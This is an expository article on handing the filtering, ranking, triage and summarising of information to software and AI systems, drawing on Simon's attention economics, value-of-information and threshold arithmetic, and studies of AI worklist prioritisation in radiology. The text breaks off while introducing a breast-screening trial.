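# Delegating the Filtering and Prioritising of Information to Automated Systems

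## Scarce attention and the delegation of reading

Most organisations receive more messages, alerts, documents and search results than their people can read, so someone or something has to decide which items a person sees first, which come later and which never appear. Secretaries, clerks, editors and junior analysts have long done this work, and software now does a growing part of it. The software ranges from spam rules that block messages to AI agents, which take several steps by themselves, such as searching, opening pages and writing a report. People delegate reading because it saves time, but the person who acts has then not seen most of the material and usually cannot tell what is missing.

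By late 2026 such delegation is routine. Mail services block spam, sort the remaining messages into categories and summarise long threads. Personal agents go through a user's mail and calendar and report what needs an answer. Security teams use software to group and score alerts before an analyst opens any, because there are far more than a shift can review. Hospitals use programs that examine scans as they arrive and move those showing a suspected brain bleed towards the top of the radiologist's worklist. Radiologists normally still read every scan eventually, whereas nobody reviews every blocked message or low-scoring alert.

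### Attention as the scarce resource

Most thinking on the subject rests on an argument that Herbert Simon made before any of these products existed. Simon, an American scholar of organisations who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in Economics, made it in a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". *Information and Attention* (2025), an essay that applies the talk to project work, quotes the central passages. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. A world with plenty of information is therefore short of attention, and an organisation has to decide how to divide the attention it has.

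Somebody who did nothing but read would get through roughly 23 gigabytes of text in a lifetime, which would fit on a memory stick. *One in a Million* (2012) assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute, at which a gigabyte takes 11,000 hours to read, and estimates that a person is awake and active for about 250,000 hours in a lifetime.

Simon then argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested to friends that they work out what the *New York Times* really cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The same calculation applies to office memos. If a manager spends ten minutes on a memo and sends it to 300 people, who each spend two minutes reading it, the memo takes up ten hours of their time, which no budget shows.

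From this Simon concluded that an information-processing system, whether a computer or an office unit, should be judged mainly by how much information it lets an organisation withhold from everybody else's attention. Designers usually start from the information a system will supply, which Simon thought was backwards. A system can save attention by receiving and storing material that would otherwise go to other people, or by turning its input into output that takes less time to read. Either way, it reduces the load only if it absorbs more information "previously received by others" than it produces.

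That condition is stricter than it looks, because it counts only the reading that people used to do themselves. If A is the time they used to spend on the material that the system now takes in, and P is the time they spend on its output, Simon's condition is that A exceeds P. If somebody also spends time C checking the system, the saving is A − P − C. For example, if an office used to read 200 messages a day at a minute each, and a filter now passes on 25 of them with a five-minute digest, A is 200 minutes and P is 30. With 20 minutes of checking, the office saves 150 minutes a day. But if an agent reads 400 web pages that nobody in the office would have opened, and writes a ten-page report on them, A is zero. The report may be well worth having, but it adds ten pages to the office's reading.

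*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of the mistake, which comes from a foreign ministry. When world events were busy, the teletypes that printed incoming dispatches fell behind. The ministry thought it had a communications crisis and replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the people who read the dispatches, up to the Foreign Minister, could cope with the larger volume. The teletypes had in effect been a bad filter, because they delayed dispatches regardless of importance, and the new printers shifted the backlog to the readers.

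Simon thought sensible officials did this because they had kept habits from a time when information was hard to come by, and he mentioned Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book. He returned to the contrast in a 1978 article, quoted in *infoglut* (McCarty, 2004), which says that more information is almost always a good thing where information is scarce and decisions are few and simple.

However, a system that passes nothing would score highest under Simon's rule alone. An assessment also has to measure whether the important items got through, using recall (the share of all important items that the filter passes) and precision (the share of passed items that are important).

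### Redundancy, and conclusions without evidence

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel in 1971, thought Simon too fond of leanness. He described attention as a series of operations. A person first has to recognise roughly what deserves notice, such as something that is unfamiliar or does not fit. She then has to keep track of it, interpret it by asking what it resembles, choose and carry out a response, and learn from the result whether the response was right. Interpreting and learning both need memory. Deutsch worried in particular about how much historical knowledge Simon was ready to drop from university teaching, because many abstractions in social science lose their meaning without it.

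An automated filter typically takes over the task of recognising which items matter. Learning then becomes lopsided, because feedback arrives only for items that somebody saw, and nobody finds out what response a dropped message would have deserved.

Deutsch's answer was to accept some redundancy, so that overlapping information reaches people by more than one route. In Caulfield's paraphrase, this keeps a single bottleneck from eliminating something relevant. If one reader misses one important item in ten, and a second reader independently misses one in ten, only one item in a hundred gets past both. This calculation holds only if the readers' misses are independent. Two copies of the same program miss the same items, so the second adds cost but no protection. People are not fully independent either. *Attention and organizations*, a research survey by Jonaityte and Warglien, cites a 1958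 study which showed that industrial executives see the aspects of a situation that relate to their own department's tasks and goals. Two readers from one department are therefore probably a weaker safeguard than two from different ones. A second reader also uses some of the attention that Simon wanted to save, so an organisation has to choose how much of that saving to give up.

Even with several routes, the original material often doesn't reach the top of an organisation. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. (*60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) counts more than 29,000 citations of the book by August 2019.) For example, an engineer might go through sixty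 sensor logs from a pump, find four odd readings, judge them harmless and report that the pump is fine. Her supervisor then writes that the plant is ready, and the director reads that the project is on schedule. The four readings still exist, in a file that the director has no reason to open. She can't check the conclusion from the message she receives, because it includes none of the evidence. She can either trust the engineer or go through the logs herself, which she has no time to do.

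*Organized Futures. On the Ambiguity of the Digital Absorption of Uncertainty* describes software as a continuation of the files, lists and forms that organisations have always used to limit what their members can do. The essay adds that calculation goes further than paper did, because it removes the conversation in which colleagues work out what somebody meant, and that organisations need some remaining uncertainty to come up with anything new. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements. Its picture of strictly fixed calculation also suits forms and case-management programs better than language models, which interpret loosely worded material and may interpret it differently on another day. But a fluent paragraph from a language model can still omit the evidence and the doubts, just as the engineer's report did.

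### Five operations on one inbox

Products often combine filtering, ranking, triage, summarising and escalation, and people use these words loosely. An example inbox can show how they differ. On Monday morning, a repairs manager at a housing association has 120 messages and an hour to read them, which is enough for about 30. The messages include 50 newsletters and automatic notices, an auditor's request due on Friday, a thread of 14 messages about parking, and a tenant's note with the subject line "quick question", whose third sentence mentions a smell of gas on the stairs.

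*Filtering*, in the narrow sense, means keeping or dropping each item. If a rule sends newsletters and notices to a folder she never opens, she is left with 70 messages, still more than twice what she can read.

*Ranking* puts the items in order without dropping any, so all 120 messages stay in the list. But she stops after 30, so if the tenant's note is number 45, she won't see it on Monday. Ranking therefore becomes filtering when the reader runs out of time, even if no one chose a cut-off.

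*Triage* means sorting items by urgency or importance when the reader cannot handle them all at once, usually into groups to be handled now, today, this week, or not at all. Unlike ranking mail, triaging it requires a program to know how much time the reader has, because a "now" group of 80 messages is useless.

*Summarising* replaces items with shorter text. The program cuts the parking thread to two lines, which she welcomes. If it also shortens the tenant's note to "tenant has a question about the stairs", she does not learn about the gas. A count of dropped messages would not reveal this loss, because every message reached her in some form.

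*Escalation* takes an item out of the queue and puts it in front of somebody who can act faster or has more authority, for instance by sending the tenant's note to the on-call engineer's phone. Managers did this long before email. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a 1954 study in which Simon and his collaborators looked at the controller's department, the office that keeps the accounts, in seven organisations. Managers used the figures to judge whether they were doing well or badly and to decide which problems to look into. For the second purpose they relied on the "principle of exception", by which a superior gets involved when figures are out of line. Escalation therefore depends on somebody having an idea beforehand of what counts as out of line. A smell of gas is easy to recognise, but a tenant whose messages have grown slowly more confused over two months is much harder to notice, because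 no single message stands out.

A *filter*, in the broad sense, is any person or system that performs one or more of these operations and so decides which items reach a reader, in what order or in what shortened form. Its *selection rule* is the stated or learned rule it uses to keep, rank or drop items. The *discard pile* is everything it does not pass to the reader.

The inbox example also illustrates who has a stake in filtering. The tenant is the *sender*, who produces an item that must pass the filter. The manager is the *reader*, who acts on what gets through. The filter might be her assistant, a rule she wrote herself or a model from a software company. The family on the top floor, who have smelled nothing and written to nobody, are among the people affected by items that go unread. They are in the weakest position because, unlike the tenant, who can write again or telephone, they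 cannot complain about the handling of a message they never knew existed.

### Selecting information and making the decision

The manager has arguably delegated only the selection of information and still makes the decisions herself. Delegating selection lets somebody else determine what she will consider, which is different from letting them determine what will be done. A minister whose private office sorts the post still decides about the letters he reads, and he can ask for the others.

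Filtering is hard to separate from deciding because leaving something unread can settle what happens to it. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a post, software ranks them, and recruiters read only the top 20. Recruiters formally make every hiring decision, but the other 380 applicants are rejected solely because of the software's ranking.

Selection also shapes the decisions that people do make. According to Jonaityte and Warglien, March and Simon had already suggested that an organisation's communication channels determine which stimuli reach which members, and how aware those members are of the consequences of their actions. Two managers with the same inbox can and do act differently, but the influence of these channels can build up over time. The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that when an organisation attends to some things and responds to them, it partly creates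 the environment to which it then adapts. If a filter shows the repairs department mostly complaints about boilers, the department will hire heating engineers and stock boiler parts, and its records will soon consist mostly of boiler repairs.

Uncertainty absorption, in which the filter passes on a conclusion in place of the evidence, also blurs the line because the reader can then only accept or reject the conclusion. Some outside firms sell both the reading and the conclusion. Proxy advisers, for example, recommend to investment funds how to vote at shareholder meetings.

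How much of the decision a filter takes over depends on what happens to the items it holds back. It takes over very little if somebody eventually reads every item, or if the reader can check the held-back items in time and has some reason to do so. The radiologist's worklist comes close to this, since the program changes only the order of the scans. But moving one patient's scan up the list moves other patients' scans down, and if the program missed a patient's bleed, the delay may determine that patient's outcome.

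## What makes a piece of information important

A program that moves suspected brain bleeds up a worklist has a clear target, because doctors agree that a bleed is important and urgent. A program that sorts an inbox rarely has such a clear target. A purchasing manager might call a message important because it concerns a supplier she is watching, because it would change what she orders, because it needs an answer by noon, or because somebody else will suffer if she ignores it. A message can have any of these properties without the others, but a single "importance" score combines them.

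### Relevant to what?

Information scientists, who study how people and systems find documents, have argued since the 1950s about how being on topic differs from being useful. Saracevic (2007), in a review of three decades of this work, treats relevance as a relation, meaning that an item is always relevant *to* something. He distinguishes five kinds. System relevance is the match a program computes between an item and a query. An item has topical relevance if it is about the subject of the query. Cognitive relevance depends on what the user already knows, situational relevance (or utility) on the user's task or decision, and affective relevance on the user's goals and feelings.

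Search systems mostly select items by topic, because they can compare the words of a query with the words of a document. Language models now also compare meanings, but a close match still shows only that an item is on the right topic. Dagobert Soergel, whose scheme Saracevic reports, added two tests. The user has to be able to understand and use the item, and it has to contain something new to her. A supplier's annual report is on topic, but if the manager read it last week, it has no utility for her today.

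In Soergel's scheme, information must be on the topic to be useful. Stephen Harter disagreed, and showed how articles that were not about his research topics were still relevant to the problems he was working on. Similarly, news of a flood in the town where a supplier has its only factory can matter to the supplier's customers even if it never mentions the supplier.

The choice of meaning also affects how well a filter appears to perform. Recall and precision date from a 1955 proposal. Saracevic explains that they measure how closely a system's selection of relevant items matches a person's. Suppose 100 messages concern the supplier and three of them would change the manager's decision. A filter that passes the other 97 and drops those three has a recall of 97% if the judges marked items for topic, but zero if they marked them for usefulness.

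### What a warning is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, published an exact definition of how useful information is for a decision. The value of an item is the expected result with it minus the expected result without it, where "expected" means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of an umbrella. If there is a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit, the expected loss from going out without an umbrella is $50. A forecast has value only if it improves the choice of whether to buy one.

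A firm's choice of supplier has the same structure. Suppose the supplier has a 10% chance of failing, a failure would cost the firm $150,000, and switching beforehand costs $20,000. Without a warning, the firm should stay, because staying costs an average of $15,000 (10% of $150,000), which is less than the cost of switching. With a perfect warning, the firm switches only in the one case in ten where the supplier is going to fail, which costs $2,000 on average, so the warning is worth $13,000.

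That figure is the most the firm should pay for a warning service before anyone knows whether a warning will come. If one comes, acting on it saves $130,000. If none comes, the firm can infer that the supplier is sound, but this is worth nothing because it was going to stay anyway. If the chance of failure were 20%, however, staying would cost $30,000 on average and the firm would switch by default. The all-clear would then be the valuable message, because it would save the firm the $20,000 cost of switching unnecessarily. A filter therefore needs information about what the reader would do if she heard nothing in order to identify which report matters.

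If the firm cannot switch, perhaps because nobody else makes the part, the warning is worth nothing, because the expected cost is $15,000 with or without it. The manager may still want to know, to build up stock or tell her customers, but then the value comes from those other decisions.

Urgency is the rate at which this value falls as the item waits. If the firm can switch at any time until Friday evening, the warning keeps its full value until then and loses all of it overnight. A $500 discount that ends at noon on Monday is worth far less than the warning but is more urgent. Sorting items by value alone would let the discount lapse even when the manager had time for both, and sorting them by deadline alone could fill the manager's week with discounts.

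Howard's definition also counts only what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. Suppose a failure would cost a hospital that relies on the firm's products another $400,000. The manager should still stay if she uses only her own figures. With the hospital's loss included, staying costs $55,000 on average, and she should switch without waiting for a warning. Saracevic's five kinds of relevance leave a similar gap. He allows that situational relevance may extend to social and cultural factors, but every kind starts from a query or its user, not from the people the user's decision affects.

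### Items that have no fixed value of their own

Many filters score each item separately and pass on the highest-scoring ones. This works if an item's value does not depend on what else the reader sees, but in some common cases the value does depend on that.

The simplest case is a second copy of the same warning. Scored alone, each copy is worth $13,000. Once the manager has read one, the other is worth nothing, but both scores stay high. Ten copies can therefore fill the top ten places on her list. A second copy has some value as insurance, which was Karl Deutsch's argument for redundancy. If she has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking the first copy, and the second would reach her independently, the second is worth a tenth of $13,000, or $1,300.

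Weak signals are harder to assess. With the supplier's figures, switching becomes worthwhile once the chance of failure passes 13.3%, which is $20,000 divided by $150,000. Suppose three signs turn up: a late invoice, a departing finance director and a request for payment in advance. Each multiplies the odds of failure by 1.3, and they are independent apart from their common cause. One sign raises the chance of failure from 10% to 12.6%, so the firm still stays and the sign is worth nothing by itself. All three together raise it to 19.6%. Staying would then cost about $29,400 on average, about $9,400 more than switching. A filter that correctly assessed each message on its own by its effect on the decision would discard all three.

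In 1971 the information scientist William Cooper proposed a definition of what he called logical relevance. A stored sentence is relevant to a question if it belongs to a minimal set of sentences that together imply an answer, so it can be relevant without answering anything alone. Because the definition requires strict implication, it suits a store of facts better than a mailbox whose messages only hint at answers. Scientific papers can combine in a looser way. Saracevic describes how Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser spent a decade using published articles to connect medical findings that nobody had previously related, and how clinical tests later confirmed the connections. One article might link a diet to a change in the blood, for example, and another might link that change to a disease, while neither looks important to a reader interested in the diet and the disease.

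A designer can deal with duplicates by scoring each item according to what it adds to those already passed. This method still misses weak signals that matter only in combination, because the first one adds nothing by itself and is never passed. Scoring combinations of items would catch them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An inbox of 120 messages contains 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three. A language model that reads the whole inbox at once can detect some combinations without listing them all, but only among the messages in its input.

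The third difficulty is that an item may show that the reader is asking the wrong question. While the manager is wondering whether the supplier will fail, an engineer circulates a memo saying that next year's product will not use the part. The manager's best course may now be to buy six months' stock and let the contract end. A filter looking for signs of supplier trouble would give the memo a low score. Howard's formula compares results only over a given list of actions, here "stay" and "switch", so it doesn't help until somebody adds the new option. Someone who had already listed that option could calculate the memo's value, but would have little need for the memo.

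Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, reach a related result for predictions. People combine an AI's prediction with their own checks and other statistical models, so the prediction's economic value depends on what those other sources provide. Training a model to be as accurate as possible on average is therefore generally not the best way to make it useful. A model that is slightly less accurate on average may be worth more if it is right when its users would otherwise go wrong.

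### Prediction and judgement

All of these calculations used two kinds of number. The 10% is an estimate of what will happen, and the $150,000 and $20,000 show how much it would matter. Economists who write about AI distinguish between the two. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) write in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* that prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes and judgement assigns values to their consequences.

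Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use card fraud as an example in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. If a bank knew for certain whether a payment was fraudulent, it could easily decide whether to approve it. Since it does not know, it has to work out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to let a thief through. They call the process of finding out these payoffs "judgement", and assume that it takes time and effort.

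In their model, a perfect prediction can be worth nothing without judgement. Suppose a safe option always pays 10, while a risky one pays either 20 or −10 depending on the circumstances, and the decision-maker hasn't worked out which circumstances lead to which payoff. Both payoffs seem equally likely to her, so she expects an average of 5 from the risky option and chooses the safe one. Even if a machine predicts the circumstances with certainty, she still doesn't know what the risky option pays in them, so her choice doesn't change. If she also uses judgement to work out the payoff, she can take the risky option in the half of cases where it pays 20 and the safe one in the rest. She then averages 15, minus the cost of working out the payoff.

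The loss from waiting explains why people under time pressure fall back on defaults. Suppose she has an even chance in each period of working out the payoff, and each period of waiting reduces what she finally receives by 10%. Thinking is then worth about 13.6, more than the safe 10. If each period of waiting reduces it by 60% instead, thinking is worth only about 9.4, and she does better to take the safe option immediately.

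*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), by the same economists, distinguishes two skills. "Payoff judgment" is knowing which action suits a given situation, and the fraud example requires it. "Opportunity judgment" is noticing that there is a problem to solve or an improvement to make. The engineer's memo requires opportunity judgment, because the manager has to see that her question has changed before she can compare payoffs.

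### Can a filter score importance without judgement?

The distinction supports an argument that a filter which only predicts cannot score importance at all. It goes as follows.

1. An item is important to a reader to the extent that it improves the expected result of what she does.
2. An expected result depends both on how likely each outcome is and on how much it is worth.
3. The text of an item and the record of past events are evidence of how likely outcomes are. They do not settle what the outcomes are worth, because two readers can agree on every probability and still value the outcomes differently.
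4. Therefore a filter that only predicts cannot determine how important an item is.

A filter that ranks the housing association's inbox by probability alone can put trivial messages above urgent ones. If there is a 60% chance that a delivery of printer paper will be late and a 2% chance that a tenant's report of a smell of gas means a serious leak, the filter puts the paper first. Any cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, whether or not its designer thought about it. A filter that raises the alarm only above 50%, for example, treats the two errors as equally bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) sets the cut-off at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. For the supplier this again gives 13.3%, since a false alarm costs $20,000 and a miss costs $130,000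 more than switching in time would have.

The first premise leaves out people other than the reader, but including them only adds more outcomes that somebody has to value. The third premise is easier to dispute, because people's choices are evidence of what they value, and a program can learn from that evidence much as it learns anything else. If a manager has repeatedly switched suppliers at a 15% risk of failure and stayed at 10%, a program can infer that she puts the cost of switching between 10% and 15% of the cost of a failure. She can also tell the program directly, by writing "always show me anything about gas" or by entering the two costs.

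Agrawal and colleagues have themselves moved towards this reply. In their 2019 chapter, they assumed that an AI could not work out a person's payoffs except through simple experiments in closed settings, although they accepted that people could program their judgement into a machine for situations that come up often. By 2025 they were writing that generative AI provides aspects of both payoff and opportunity judgement.

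The reply refutes the claim that a person must value each item as it arrives. It is strongest for decisions that the reader makes often and whose results she feels herself, and weaker for others. A manager who has never dealt with a gas leak has left no record of how she would weigh one. Her choices are evidence of what she cares about, but not much evidence of what matters to the family on the top floor. She may also open messages out of habit or because of a catchy subject line, so a filter trained on her clicks learns what she tends to open, which may differ from what is important.

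Instructions fail in a different way, because people write them for the situations they think of. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole on the same problem in contracts. Anyone can foresee that the price of oil might rise, but the parties may not think of it, and so leave the contract price unadjusted. An instruction to report "anything that threatens deliveries" also leaves open how large a threat has to be. A language model will apply some threshold, possibly one shaped by its own leanings. In 2026 research described on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan and Foster found that six models all required a higher expected return before accepting more risk.

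A filter therefore needs values, and its designer has to decide where to put them. Gans compares two designs. One trains a model only to estimate probabilities and accounts for the severity of different errors afterwards, when setting the cut-off. The other accounts for it during training, by penalising some errors more than others. In theory the two can lead to identical decisions, but in practice training also includes controls that discourage extreme scores, and combined with the penalties these can blur distinctions that the reader needs. If one supplier has a 5% risk and another 30%, a firm with accurate scores for both can move its cut-off whenever the cost of switching changes, but no cut-off can separate the suppliers if training has merged their scores.

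Gans therefore favours keeping values out of training when aims may change or users differ. His proof assumes that building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning more, and he warns designers to check this assumption for some common ways of weighting errors. He also makes an exception for readers who would find detailed probabilities too taxing to work with, and who can do better with a system that already weights errors for them. That exception may cover a large share of filters, since organisations usually install them because their readers are overloaded. A manager with 120 messages and an hour to read them wants a short list, and whoever sets the cut-off for that list also decides how many false alarms are acceptable for each real failure caught.

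## How triage systems score, rank and discard

Most triage programs, whether they sort emails, scans or security alerts, turn each item into features, combine the features into a score, compare the score with a cut-off, and put the items that pass into a queue.

For an email, the features might include the sender, certain words and how often the reader has answered that sender before. Older programs give each feature a weight and add up the weights. Suppose every message starts at −6, the word "gas" adds 4, a tenant's address adds 1 and a mailing-list header subtracts 3. The tenant's note about the smell on the stairs totals −1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts that total into an estimated 27% chance that the note is important, compared with 0.25% for a message with none of these features. A language model reads the whole text and needs no hand-picked features, but the product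 around it still needs a score or label from the model before it can sort anything.

The cut-off can be a threshold or a fixed number of places. A threshold passes every item that scores above some value, so the reader's workload varies with the number of incoming items. A "top-k" cut passes the k highest-scoring items, which keeps the workload constant. The choice matters most when many urgent items arrive at once. If a storm brings the repairs manager 60 urgent messages and her filter passes only the top 30, it drops at least half of the urgent ones, however good its scores are. A threshold would pass nearly all of them, but she would not have time to get through them all.

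### Setting the threshold

Suppose an item has a probability p of being important. Let M be the cost of missing an important item and R the cost of reading one that turns out not to matter. Dropping the item costs pM on average, and passing it costs (1 − p)R. Passing is therefore cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

p > R / (R + M).

This rule gave 13.3% for the supplier. If a needless read takes two minutes and a miss causes 198 minutes of extra work, the threshold is 2/200, or 1%. Most organisations can't put a figure on M for a whole inbox, but they can work backwards from a threshold. A threshold of 1% implies a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless read, and a manager can at least say whether she agrees.

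The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about one in a hundred items scored at 1% is important. It also assumes the reader has time for everything that passes. If she doesn't, each needless item keeps her from reaching a better one, and R has to include that loss. A top-k cut has the same effect as raising R until exactly k items clear the threshold.

### Ten thousand items a week

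Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 items a week, of which 1% are important. Its filter passes 95% of the important items (its recall) and 5% of the unimportant ones (its false alarm rate). It therefore passes 95 of the 100 important items and 495 of the 9,900 others. The reader gets 590 items, of which 16% are important. The filter discards the other 9,410, including five important ones.

The filter classifies 95% of items correctly, but a program that discarded everything would classify 99% correctly. Of the items the filter discards, 99.95% are discarded correctly, mostly because important items are rare. The five important items it wrongly discards are hard to find, since a random sample of 300 discarded items would contain none of them about 85% of the time.

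Moving the threshold to reduce misses increases needless reads, and vice versa. In the table, the scores of important and unimportant items are assumed to form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the middle row matches the figures above.

| Threshold | Lowest chance of importance that passes | Important items passed | Important items missed | Needless reads | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
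| Strict | 8.7% | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| Middle | 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Loose | 0.3% | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 33 needless reads for each extra important item found, and moving from the middle one to the loose one adds 165. If missing an important item is as bad as 100 needless reads, the weekly misses and needless reads together are as bad as 1,799 needless reads with the strict threshold, 995 with the middle one and 1,190 with the loose one, so the middle one is best. If a miss is only as bad as 20 needless reads, the strict threshold is best.

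With the middle threshold, about one in six items on the reader's list matters, but an item that only just clears the threshold has a one in a hundred chance of mattering. Complaints that the bottom of the list is tedious are therefore not evidence that the threshold is wrong.

If the base rate is halved, so that only 50 of the 10,000 items are important, the filter still catches 95% of them, but the reader's list shrinks only from 590 items to 545, and precision falls from 16% to under 9%. The same filter would have a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the items were important, so a buyer who sees only that figure learns very little about what her own staff will receive.

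Even at 16% precision, using the filter is much better than the realistic alternative of one person reading items in order of arrival. At a minute each, all 10,000 items would take 167 hours to read. In a 40-hour week, she could read 2,400 and would find about 24 of the 100 important ones, even if her attention never slipped. The filter's 590 items take her less than ten hours to read and include 95 of the important ones.

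### What moving one item does to the others

Ranking a queue shortens the wait for some items by lengthening it for others. Suppose ten scans, each of which takes six minutes to read, are waiting for one radiologist, and one is urgent. If the scans are in random order, the urgent one waits 27 minutes on average. Moving it to the front removes that wait but delays the scans it overtakes, 4.5 on average, by six minutes each. The other patients therefore wait a total of 27 minutes longer on average, and the ten waits add up to 270 minutes in either order.

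Moving the urgent scan forward is worthwhile if a minute matters more to that patient than to the others. False alarms reduce the time saved. If the program flags five of the ten scans and the radiologist reads those five in order of arrival, the urgent one still waits 12 minutes on average, so the program saves only 15 minutes.

In a real department, scans keep arriving, and the benefit of triage depends on how busy the department is. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled this for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software. They assumed one radiologist working at 80% of capacity, ten minutes per scan, disease in 10% of patients, and a program with 95% recall and an 11% false alarm rate. Under standard queueing formulas, the average wait without the program is 40 minutes.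 In the model, the program saved patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average. At 30% of capacity, the average wait is only about four minutes, so the program can save little time.

Patients whose disease the program misses lose the most. In the busy department, the same formulas give them an average wait of about 49 minutes, nine minutes longer than with no program, because flagged scans keep going ahead of theirs. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, warned that a missed urgent X-ray could face an "extremely and dangerously long" delay at the end of the list. A department can limit these delays by bringing forward any scan that has waited longer than a set time.

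Most of these programs look for only one condition, so patients with a different urgent condition are also worse off. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a program that moves scans with a suspected blockage of a large brain artery to the front of the queue. Patients with bleeding under the skull's lining, who also need prompt care, were delayed by an average of under 15 minutes at the setting that helped the blockage patients most. When the program flagged more scans than that, the delay grew to about 50 minutes and the blockage patients gained less.

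In this simulation, each blockage patient gained more time than each bleed patient lost, no matter how busy the department was. But the simulated queue contained about four bleed patients for every blockage patient, so comparing individual patients understates the total delay to bleed patients. A hospital can add a second program for bleeds, but this delays patients with other urgent conditions that have no program.

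### Trials of AI worklists in radiology

Hospital data fit the queueing model fairly well. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,252 chest scans from before and after a Chicago hospital installed a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 69 minutes to 47. At nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, it went from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could easily be chance. The queueing model had predicted reductions of 30 minutes and 2 minutes.

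A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital, and the researchers had to exclude another 5,327 scans because the recorded times put the report before the scan. The earlier studies they list disagree widely. For clots found on scans done for another reason, one hospital cut the median time to a report from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148. Another found no significant change. Triage can save more time on scans that sit in a routine queue for days than on scans that a radiologist reads within the hour.

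A faster report helps the patient only if the next step also happens sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this in a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays up the list. Radiologists could see the software's markings on all days, so the trial measured the effect of the ordering alone. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly, at 44 days with the reordering and 46 without.

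The hospitals probably had no spare capacity to act on the earlier reports. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray, 88 of them on days with reordering and 84 on the other days. An earlier, smaller study by members of the same team had staff report X-rays immediately and also changed what happened next, by sending patients straight to a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

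Stroke care is different because a team is standing by. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a study in which AI detection of blocked brain arteries was associated with a 22-minute reduction in the time from scan to alerting the team. The time from the patient's arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 23 minutes, so practically all of the time saved on the alert carried through to treatment.

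*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings. Eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later with AI. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Reordering alone can't explain this, because it would have made the normal X-rays wait longer, and their average also fell, from 826 minutes to 88. The software also drafted the reports, which cut the median time spent on each from two minutes to 32 seconds, so most of the gain probably came from faster reporting.

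### Labels that stand in for importance

A scoring model learns from past items that somebody has marked as important or not. Labelling takes a lot of reading when important items are rare. If 1% of items are important, someone has to read 50,000 to collect 500 important examples. Developers therefore often use a substitute label that already exists in the records, such as whether the reader clicked on or replied to an item, or how much money the organisation later spent on the case.

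Replies can be a misleading sign of importance. The repairs manager answers contractors by email but telephones tenants. Suppose she replied to 60% of contractors' messages last year and 10% of tenants'. A model that treats a reply as the sign of importance will tend to put contractors first. The gas note may even be labelled unimportant in the training data because she rang the tenant straight away instead of replying by email. Clicks have the added problem that people click more on whatever is at the top, so each ranking helps to produce the labels used for the next.

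Testing the model on more of the same data won't reveal the problem. It could have 95% recall for messages that get a reply and still do badly on messages that matter.

In the best-known case, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with patients' medical records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7%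 to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires providers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, still lists badly chosen substitute labels among the characteristic errors of these systems.

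### Programs and people on the same task

Whether a filter that misses 5% of important items is unsafe depends partly on how many of those items human readers would miss. Readers get tired and interrupted, and they disagree with one another. The strongest evidence on this comes from breast screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how, in the other group, software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support.

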